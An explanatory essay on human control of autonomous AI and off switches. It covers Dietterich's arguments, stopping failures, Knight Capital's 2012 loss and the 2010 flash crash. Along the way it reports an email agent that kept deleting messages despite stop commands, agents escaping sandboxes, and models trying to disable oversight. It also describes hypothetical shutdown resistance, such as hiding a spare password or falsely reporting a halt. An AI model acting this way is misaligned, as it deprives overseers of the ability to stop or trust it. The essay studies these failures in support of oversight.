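# Human control over autonomous AI systems and the need for an off switch

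## What is an off switch for an AI system?

An off switch for an AI system is any means by which people can halt it, whether or not it cooperates. In September 2015 Tom Dietterich, an Oregon State University professor and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked what would happen if AI systems had a bug, caused "damage to the economy or people", and had no off switch. Computerworld's *Overcoming our fears and avoiding robot overlords* reported his question, which he asked at a forum on future technologies held by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

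Lawmakers and financial regulators usually call an off switch a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harm. Refineries and chemical plants routinely have such systems. A refinery has valves to close, but it is less obvious what to shut off in an AI system. That depends on what the system consists of and how much it does without people.

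### Agents and autonomy

The AI systems that most need an off switch are agents, which act on their own over many steps, for example by running code, moving money or sending messages. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the term has no standard definition. OpenAI emphasizes that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own steps and tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their access to tools. A system with direct access to file systems, browsers and outside services can take actions as well as describe them.

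A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive by email. The agent checks each one against the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details, schedules a transfer for the due date and writes to the supplier to say the money is coming. It processes a few hundred invoices a week, many of them at night.

This agent's autonomy has little to do with how good it is at the job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make. The company could run the same software with a clerk who approves every payment before it leaves. It could also let the agent pay by itself, either while the clerk watches the list of transfers and can step in, or with no way for anyone to step in. Many other arrangements fall between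 these. Graded scales of automation go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), and the car industry has its own for automated driving. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

People mean different things by "fully autonomous", the top of the scale. At Feng and colleagues' observer level, the user's only control over the agent is an emergency off switch that ends all its activity. Dietterich used the term more strictly. FedScoop's *Why AI’s future is risky (but not scary)* (2015) quoted him as saying that a fully autonomous system is by definition one over which people have no control, and that nobody should ever create one. By that definition, a payments agent that runs for months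 without anyone checking it is not fully autonomous if somebody can halt it.

Products on the market already cover most of this range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that a business agent's autonomy can increase sharply between configuration and deployment. A person chooses the triggers and permitted actions during configuration, but after that an incoming email may be enough to start the agent, with no human involved in the task. Agents built on HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, require approval for their actions by default, but automatically triggered ones can run in the background without it. A company could similarly change its clerk's role from approving the payments agent's actions to only watching them, without thinking of it as a large decision.

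### Why an agent has no power cord

Unplugging a desk lamp turns it off, but nothing similar works for an agent built on a language model, as the example of one invoice shows.

The model itself is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy can run it. The weights sit on servers that usually belong to an AI company or a cloud provider, not to the firm that is paying its suppliers, and they serve many customers at once. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Switching off the model would stop the supplier payments, but it would also interrupt the work of many other customers.

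The model produces only text. When the invoice arrives, an ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, sends its contents to the model. The model returns a request, such as to pay 4,200 euros to a certain account. The harness passes the request to a tool, which is software that can act in the outside world, and the tool instructs the bank. The harness then sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Perez rightly emphasizes this arrangement. A model's output becomes an action only through the program that holds the relevant account, so writing "I will not stop" has no effect by itself. If the company cancels the password to the bank account, the payments stop whatever the model writes next.

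These parts can fail or be stopped separately. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran each agent inside a single container, a sealed-off compartment on a server. When the container died, the run ended too, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, so stopping the container was much like pulling a power cord. But any fault could also wipe out hours of work. Anthropic therefore separated the harness from the sandbox where the agent's code runs, stored the event log outside both, and moved the passwords into a vault that the sandbox cannot reach. Now if the sandbox fails, the harness can have a new one set up. If the harness crashes, a new harness reads the log and resumes from the last event. This design is sensible, but recovery software that cannot distinguish a crash from a deliberate halt will restart an agent that someone meant to stop.

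So anyone who wants to stop the payments agent can intervene at the model, the harness, the tools or the bank account, and a different organisation may well control each one.

### Kinds of stopping

People use "stop" for several different interventions, and with the payments agent they have quite different results.

| What people do | Effect on the payments agent | What continues anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
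| Throttle it | It sends ten payments an hour instead of a hundred | Wrong payments, only more slowly |
| Interrupt it | It halts, or the clerk takes over, and it may resume later | Transfers that the bank already has on its schedule |
| Shut it down | It halts and does not run again unless people restart it | The same scheduled transfers |
| Withdraw one capability | It can no longer send transfers | Emails telling suppliers that money is coming |
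| Reverse what it did | The company recalls payments or asks for the money back | The agent itself, unless someone also halts it |

Perez distinguishes between a soft stop, where people reduce a system's permissions or tools, and a hard stop, where they revoke its identity and authorisations altogether. Any of these measures can also be narrow or broad. Ji and colleagues contrast cutting power to one chip with cutting it to a whole data centre, and warn that the broader action may do more collateral damage.

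Reversal differs from the rest because it concerns past actions. As Perez points out, a successful halt does not undo anything, and undoing can be harder than halting. In one scenario from that study, an agent liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Halting the agent takes a moment, but unwinding the trades is slow, costly and never complete.

A halt should leave the system in a safe state, in which neither the system nor whatever it was controlling does further harm. Switching off a lamp is safe, but abruptly halting a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check. The payments agent lies somewhere between. It is in a safe state when no more transfers leave, no invoice is left partway through payment, somebody has dealt with the transfers scheduled for next week, and the company's books agree with the bank's.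 Even this state is safe only for a while, because within weeks the halt will hurt small suppliers waiting for their money.

### The stopping sequence

Every stop, by whatever means, takes five steps:

1. A person or a monitoring program notices the fault.
2. Someone decides to stop the system.
3. The order goes out and arrives.
4. The order takes effect.
5. The system reaches a safe state.

If any one of them fails, the whole can fail. Suppose that after a software update, the payments agent starts misreading credit notes, which suppliers issue to reduce a bill, as new invoices. It then pays suppliers the amounts they have just deducted from what the company owes.

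Quite possibly nobody notices, because each payment goes to a real supplier, for a plausible amount, against a genuine document, and suppliers rarely complain about being paid. Perez describes this type of failure, in which no single step warrants a stop and the problem shows only in the aggregate. Someone would have to look at the aggregate to catch it, but of the thirty agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them once they had hit a limit.

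The person who sees a danger may not be the person authorized to stop the agent. The clerk might spot the pattern on a Saturday but have no permission to suspend the agent, while the finance director, who has permission, is on a flight. Perez gives a starker example, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system.

Suppose a director types "stop" into an agent's message window, but the agent reads new messages only between batches, and the current batch has four hours left to run. Staufer and colleagues found a similar problem in two browser agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, which gave users no real way to intervene between the start of a task and its end. An agent may also obey an order from someone with no right to give it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files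 and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A system may also receive an order to stop and keep going. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at the technology company Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting her emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Yue could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", as PC Gamer quoted her. There she stopped it out-of-band, which means through a channel the system neither reads nor controls. A typed command is more text for the model to process, while ending the program on its host machine does not depend on the model. Even that might not have stopped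 the payments agent, if recovery software had started a new copy from the log.

Finally, the director cancels the agent's access to the bank while the agent is partway through a batch of sixty payments. It had instructed the bank to make 35 of them, entered 31 of those in the company's books, and told all sixty suppliers that their money was on its way. The bank now has four payments that are missing from the books, so if someone restarts the agent from the books, it will make those four again. Halted agents in general leave behind tasks they have scheduled and instructions they have sent. According to Perez, a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

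### Why stops fail

These breakdowns happened because nobody built a switch, people used the switch too late, or the system interfered with it. A fix for one of these three causes may not help with the others.

The missing switch is probably the most common of the three. Twenty of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues studied have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four act autonomously but have none on record: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Their index is based on public information and correspondence with developers, not product tests, so some of these agents may have an undocumented switch, though that would be little help to a user who didn't know about it.

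Perez looked for the same gap in 1,213 incidents of actual harm from a public database of AI failures. In about 80 percent of them, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system; companies, service providers, agencies and courts were responsible for the rest. The 80 percent somewhat overstates how often a switch was missing, because it includes cases in which a stop was available but unused, no stop was feasible, or a product was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. Few of the incidents involved agents, which is another limitation. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. A payments agent that loses money falls into both categories, so the company might lack either.

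Even when an off switch exists, people may use it too late. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them. Software makes such delays more damaging. An agent that sends one transfer a second would send 1,200 in twenty minutes.

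The remaining cause has no parallel in escalators. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism. For example, a payments agent might store a spare copy of its bank password, or report that it had halted and carry on. Behaviour by which a system prevents or delays its own shutdown is usually called shutdown resistance, and other failures to stop are easily mistaken for it. Yue's agent ignored her commands, but her explanation was that the instruction to ask first had dropped out when the software condensed a long history to save space. That explains how the deletions began better than why they continued. Even so, calling it resistance when an agent keeps running after a stop command requires evidence that the agent had the command available and acted to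 defeat it.

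## Why does Tom Dietterich argue that humans must keep control?

Dietterich's case for an off switch does not assume that AI systems will fight back. It assumes only that they will fail, as all software does, after people have put them in charge of something important. Dietterich spent his career building learning systems and was the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society, so this was a warning from inside the field. He made his case in pieces, mostly in talks, interviews and short articles from 2014 and 2015. Put together, it runs as follows:

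1. AI systems are software, so they contain bugs and people can attack them.
2. Systems that learn from data make further errors of their own.
3. People are giving these systems decisions on which lives and economies depend.
4. Therefore people must be able to stop or correct them.
5. Therefore nobody should build a fully autonomous system.

The conclusions also depend on the assumptions that testing cannot remove all the errors beforehand and that people who step in usually improve matters. Dietterich gave good reasons to think testing will fall short, but some of his examples cast doubt on whether people usually help when they step in.

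### Bugs, attacks and learned errors

"Smart software is first of all, software," Dietterich said at the DARPA forum, as FedScoop reported. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), which he wrote with Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, points to ordinary software errors that have led to deaths and extremely costly failures. Engineers already test the software in autopilots and spacecraft to a high standard, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted similar practices for AI.

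Attackers can add errors deliberately. In what Dietterich called a "training-set poison" attack, someone contaminates the data a system will learn from so that the finished system benefits the attacker. A fraudster might slip doctored invoices into the examples a company uses to train its payments agent, so that the agent later accepts a particular kind of fake. A programmer could not find the problem by reading the agent's code.

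Machine learning also produces errors when there is no attacker. On Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, in an interview from 2023 or later, Dietterich traced this to how the field came to define success. Early researchers expected a learning program to find the one right answer. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant then proposed a looser standard, "probably approximately correct" learning. The program must, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, learn a rule that is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. Both numbers can be small, but in general they are not zero, hence Dietterich's slogan that machine learning "means always having to say you're sorry". A payments agent that met this standard with ε at 1 percent could still get four of 400 invoices wrong in a week, even if no one made a mistake in building it.

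Such a guarantee no longer holds when the world changes. Dietterich told Neumann in *AI Profiles* (2019) that learned components fail if the data they receive stop resembling the data they learned from. A program trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object will assign even an entirely new object to one of the thousand. *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018) describes how Dietterich's group worked on this "open category problem". Their method gives every object an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because nobody can collect labelled examples of every kind of object that the designers failed to think of.

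The group's solution is to subtract the expected number of false alarms from the total number of alarms. Suppose a fleet of cars photographs 1,000 objects, and engineers estimate that 100 of them are of unfamiliar kinds, without knowing which. The engineers can tell from the labelled training data that, at a certain threshold, 3 percent of familiar objects set off the alarm, which would be 27 of the 900. If 126 objects in the sample set it off, about 99 of those must be unfamiliar, so the threshold catches 99 of the 100. Overestimating the number of unfamiliar objects does not reduce safety, because it leads the engineers to choose a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms but lets fewer unfamiliar objects through.

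Computerworld reported that Dietterich called at the forum for "mathematical theories to ensure we can maintain control". This result is a small part of such a theory. It guarantees, with high probability, that a car will notice nearly all unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't determine what the car should do next. Pulling over is often sensible, but if the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, braking hard may cause a collision. Dietterich had no general answer, only the rule of thumb that "removing energy from the system is a good idea".

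### What the systems control

Dietterich divided AI into tools, such as Siri or IBM's Watson, and autonomous systems, such as the programs that run high-speed trading for hedge funds. Errors matter more in autonomous systems because they act on their own answers, whereas a person can ignore a tool's answer. Dietterich saw more danger in this autonomy than in intelligence. He said that Google's search engine already had broader knowledge than any human librarian, but that this had not brought it closer to acting on its own.

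For the same reason, Dietterich and Horvitz asked what a system can access before asking how intelligent it is. They imagined an autonomous system with access to devices that synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, to large weapons systems or to major portions of the world's financial markets. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". Trading programs that lose fortunes within minutes are an example.

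An off switch would help with some of the five near-term risks that the two list. Halting a system limits the damage from a bug or a cyberattack. It also helps with what they call the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, where a system follows a badly worded instruction literally, as when a passenger asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. Stopping a system can be risky under shared autonomy, because the danger there comes from the handover between machine and person, and a stop is itself a handover. An off switch would not help with the fifth risk, that automation widens the gap between what an economy produces and what typical workers earn.

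### Why the case needs no superintelligence

The most realistic dangers of AI are mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks, according to *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), an Oregon State University news release about Tom Dietterich's views. Dietterich said the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work", and he considered self-aware machines bent on extermination closer to science fiction than to fact. His concern does not depend on machines that outdo people, which were the starting point for an older worry about control. Alan Turing told a BBC radio audience in 1951 that, even if people kept thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species should feel greatly humbled.

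He also doubted that AI would take over suddenly. At the forum he denied that AI is a "threshold" phenomenon, in which computers are less capable than people one day and vastly more capable the next. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) gives one of his reasons: learning systems run out of memory. A personal assistant he had worked on for DARPA filled its disks in about a week. This argument against runaway improvement is much weaker now, because storage has grown and agents condense their own histories. But Dietterich was right that machine "forgetting" deserved more study. Summer Yue blamed such condensing for her email agent's deletions.

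Dietterich discusses runaway AI most fully in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), an essay for the website Edge. An intelligence explosion is a chain reaction in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. Dietterich argued that it cannot happen by accident, because a system would have to carry out four steps repeatedly.

The system must first run experiments, since pure reasoning extends knowledge only in a few fields such as mathematics. The experiments must then reveal simplifying structures, or shortcuts. Without a shortcut, the work needed to solve most interesting problems appears to grow exponentially with their size. A puzzle with sixty yes-or-no choices has about a billion times as many combinations as one with thirty. Next, the system must turn these discoveries into new algorithms and computing devices. Finally, it must give the new devices autonomy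 and resources so they can repeat the process and produce "offspring" of their own. Dietterich knew of no system that had done this last step, which he considered the only dangerous one. He considered regulating the automated design of algorithms and devices but expected such rules to be hard to enforce. He instead proposed limiting the resources that a design system can give to the devices it designs.

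The essay describes the present rather well. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments (Scribner, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, 2026). People still direct those experiments, which is the control Dietterich wanted them to keep. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

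The essay now looks too confident about how easily AI systems can be contained. Some people had argued that a devious system could talk its way into more resources. Dietterich replied that in practice "it is easy to limit the resources" of a new system, and that engineers do so every day when they test things. Yet Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents in a few months in which agents had escaped the "sandboxes" meant to contain them. Setting a limit is still easy, but enforcing it is harder when the system under test is good at finding flaws in software, because the limit is itself software and, by Dietterich's own first premise, has bugs. The incidents do not show that containment is impossible, but testing can no longer serve as an example of easy containment.

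Techdirt objects to calling these agents "rogue", and Dietterich had made the same point about HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told Creighton that HAL did not go rogue but did "what it had been programmed to do". In the interview with Neumann, he described the crew's death as a side effect of HAL's creativity in achieving its objective. This is the closest he comes to arguing that a system pursuing a goal may resist shutdown, and his case for control does not depend on that argument.

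### What Dietterich wanted people to build

Besides an off switch, Dietterich wanted systems that act alone most of the time but consult a human operator on difficult decisions. The notes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, call this "mixed autonomy". The military was interested because each of its drones then needed several pilots and support staff, and it wanted one pilot to control several drones. The main challenge, Dietterich said, is making sure that the system can identify difficult decisions.

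That challenge is serious. The payments agent that mistook credit notes for invoices did not consult the clerk because it classified each one as an ordinary bill. Asking for help only works when a system can detect its own uncertainty, so people also need a way to stop it when it makes errors it cannot detect.

Other speakers at the forum also considered people and machines together. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a roboticist at Cornell University, imagined a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver when snow degrades its sensors. Trevor Darrell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted redundant systems that ultimately leave people in control, with no "single point of failure".

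By 2019 Dietterich had taken this further. When Neumann asked whether the human or the AI should be in charge, he doubted that it was the right question. His model was the "high reliability organisation", a team that does dangerous work and keeps looking for anomalies and near misses. Such a team gives each decision to whoever knows most about it, regardless of rank. Dietterich noted that in operating theatres a nurse is often the first to detect a problem. An AI system could fill that role and act on the problem itself, while the human leader kept the moral responsibility.

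This idea of control is looser than the one he put forward at the forum. A leader could be responsible for a system's actions but have no way to stop it, and that responsibility would do little to protect anyone. His two positions are consistent if people may delegate any particular decision as long as they can revoke the delegation.

In the podcast interview, Dietterich explained why agents make the old problem worse, though he did not repeat his call for a ban on full autonomy. He said the mistakes of his earlier assistant software were tolerable because it only fetched documents and "the user was completely in control". An agent's text, however, can have legal effects. He recalled that people had manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into offering customers two cars for the price of one and calling the offer legally binding. He also expected agents to attack one another, and thought they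 might eventually need their own institutions, laws and police.

### What would a ban on full autonomy forbid?

Dietterich defines a fully autonomous system as one over which people have no control, so a ban on such systems is less strict than it sounds. Hardly anyone would defend building one on purpose. The ban leaves open how much control is enough, which a company needs to know when choosing between having a clerk approve a system's decisions and having a clerk watch the system.

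Two recent papers defend similar bans with different limits. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At higher levels, it chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to use and with what inputs, then whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) call a system fully autonomous only if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

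These differences matter in practice. Suppose the payments agent writes short programs to read oddly formatted invoices and runs them in a container that the company can shut down at any time.

| Who defines it | "Fully autonomous" means | Is this payments agent fully autonomous? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dietterich | People have no control over it | No, because the company can shut it down |
| Mitchell and colleagues | It writes and runs its own code beyond set constraints | On their scale yes, though the container may count as a constraint |
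| Adewumi and colleagues | It develops its own objectives without responsible oversight | No, because the company sets its objective |

The code-based definition is the easiest of the three to check but probably the least workable. Many ordinary coding agents now routinely write and run programs. A ban that covers them would forbid a large and useful industry, while the effectiveness of a ban that exempts agents running in containers would depend on how well the containers confine them.

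The arguments in the two papers also differ in strength. Mitchell and colleagues considered how increasing an agent's autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They found that several risks grow and that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". They drew on product marketing, industry surveys and earlier research but did not measure harm, so their conclusion is a reasoned judgement. Their best illustration is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

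Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments, but some, such as bias and job losses, apply to AI systems at any level of autonomy; a biased hiring program is still unfair when a person supervises it. Their more relevant arguments concern models that have tried to disable oversight or hide their reasoning, since an overseer can catch only what is visible. Like Dietterich, they do not specify where to limit autonomy, and they advise developers to decide what responsible oversight requires for each use.

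Dietterich's definition is more useful when applied to a particular system by asking who could halt it, how, and how quickly. A system can become fully autonomous by that test without anyone intending it, for instance if the only employee who knows the shutdown procedure resigns, or if the system acts too fast for anyone to stop it in time.

### Decisions too fast for people

In the GiveWell notes, Dietterich says automated decision-making is ideal for problems that need a quick solution and that machines solve better than people. Autonomy brings less benefit for slower decisions, but those are the ones in which people can intervene. This is the most awkward point for his position, because autonomy is most useful for the decisions that people are least able to control.

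The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before it finishes, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In his view, when people can't stop a machine in time, they have to rely on having given it the right instructions. Dietterich and Horvitz's "Sorcerer's Apprentice" shows how hard it is to get instructions right, so relying on them offers little reassurance.

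Even when people have time to step in, they may do it badly. Dietterich and Horvitz point to airline accidents in which pilots took over from the autopilot and misunderstood the situation. An operator who has not been paying very close attention lacks a detailed picture of what is going on and can make poor decisions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also argue that the work of supervising agents gradually erodes the skills it requires. Two of the three had called for human control of agents a year earlier. They still want it, but now think that putting a "human in the loop" is not a simple solution.

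Dietterich and Horvitz suggest keeping up with fast systems by using a second process that continually checks a system's behavior against its designers' intentions and intervenes or alerts people. Such a monitor can react in milliseconds, but it is also software with its own bugs and weaknesses, so it only helps if it is more reliable than the system it watches. That is plausible when the rule is simple. For example, a program that blocks any payment above 10,000 euros is far easier to verify than an agent that reads invoices. Greater reliability is much less plausible when the monitor has to judge whether the system is still doing what its designers intended.

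People therefore control fast systems mostly in advance, by setting limits, deciding what will trigger a halt, and choosing what the system may access. Dietterich's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since people can permanently shut down a trading program but cannot veto its individual trades.

### What could control cost?

Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, did not share Dietterich's emphasis at the forum. "If I fear anything, I fear humans more than machines," she said. She worried that fear would restrict which research scientists may do, and that society would miss opportunities as a result. Her worry applies in part to Dietterich's position, since he spoke of never creating fully autonomous systems, which would restrict researchers as well as companies. But under his definition, the rule is that people must be able to halt whatever they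 build, and this would have stopped very little of the research that Gil wanted to protect.

A stronger objection is that requiring human control could lead to deaths that autonomous systems would prevent. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves estimated that AI technology already available in 2015 could save many thousands of lives, including those lost to road accidents and medical errors. A driverless car has to brake for a child without waiting for human approval. Dietterich also told GiveWell that autonomous drones might follow the military's rules of engagement more consistently than drones with human operators, although an enemy or criminal who obtained one could give it different rules.

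These examples support letting machines make individual decisions, but they don't show that anyone is safer when a machine has no off switch. A car can brake by itself and still let its passenger order it to pull over. The harder case is when the means of control is itself dangerous. Darrell mentioned the need to protect against hackers who could take over every car in the world and drive them into a ditch. A remote switch that halts a whole fleet would be an obvious target for them, and if they used it at rush hour, the danger would come from every car obeying the order to stop.

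## How can a faulty system damage an economy before anyone stops it?

On 1 August 2012, a faulty trading program cost Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. This is the closest real case to the one Dietterich described, because a program with a bug traded directly on the stock exchanges and Knight had no procedure for halting it. The program followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so it was not an AI system. But Dietterich and Horvitz argued that a system's access matters more than its intelligence, and Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

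### One server out of eight

The details come from the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, called SMARS, took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders that it sent to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept trading even when the parent order was filled, but the fault had no effect for seven years because nothing started the function.

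In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. Its new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had formerly switched on the old Power Peg code. Reusing the flag was safe only if the Power Peg code was gone. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

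The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight employees about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg kept sending child orders for each parent order, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at a rate of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second.

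When the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an order. Such trades came from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these were coming from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

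Knight's technology team looked for the bug while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, since suspecting the latest change is usually sensible. The flag on incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It did not own many of the shares it sold and had not arranged to borrow them.

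Most of this damage happened because people at Knight did not decide in time to disconnect the router. Nobody noticed the 97 messages in time, but within minutes of the market open people knew something was wrong. They could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but they had no guidance on when to do so. The fix they made instead spread the fault. Even after the eventual halt, Knight was not safe, because it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions and had less capital than regulators require.

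Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. Certain strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, according to a footnote in the order. The firm also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

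### What a minute costs

The loss from a faulty system is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time it runs:

loss ≈ rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions, long and short combined, reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Enforcing that limit automatically might also have interrupted legitimate trading on ordinary days, but even a limit fifty times higher would have been reached within a minute.

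Real losses speed up as the system keeps running, though. Knight's buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down, so it paid more for each batch of shares it didn't want and stood to get less when it sold them. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. If prices move in proportion to the size of the position, a position twice as large loses twice as much on each share and four times as much in total. If the position also grows at a steady rate, the loss grows with the square of the time.

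| Knight stops after | Loss at a constant rate | Loss if it grows with the square of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

The right-hand column comes from only a simple model, but it is probably closer to what happened. Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, so a 1 percent fall in the whole market would have cost it only about $3.5 million. Most of the loss must have come from movements in particular stocks, many of which Knight had caused. The mistaken fix also caused more servers to send bad orders partway through, so losses in the early minutes would have been smaller still. Stopping at five minutes might well have saved more than the simple calculation suggests.

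The size of a loss also matters because a firm can absorb only so much. The Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI* puts Knight's loss at $440 million, nearly four times the firm's 2011 profit. Within a year, Knight's parent company had merged with another firm, GETCO. A $50 million loss would have been painful, but Knight would have been much better able to carry on.

### A crash without a broken program

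Unlike Knight's disaster, which began with a programming error, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did not require one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC jointly produced the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch printed an edited version of the report's summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

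Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale lasted twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size that took price and time into account had lasted more than five hours.

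The program followed its users' settings, but trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute and the program sells 9% of that volume, or 900 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and resell within moments, pass those contracts among themselves and raise the volume to 30,000. The program now sells 2,700, although no one new has bought contracts to keep. In one actual fourteen-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

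High-frequency trading programs were behaving much as usual on May 6, 2010, when E-mini S&P 500 futures lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before. It found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change when prices fell. These traders and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

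At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this safeguard acts when a cascade of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, six index points either way for the E-mini. Traders can still submit, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to set a new starting price. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

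The official report credits the pause with giving people and programs time to reassess. That is plausible, since buyers returned during those five seconds, but a single episode cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it. Even after the pause, the program that had set off the fall kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose. The exchange could halt trading without any program's cooperation because every program had to trade through its market.

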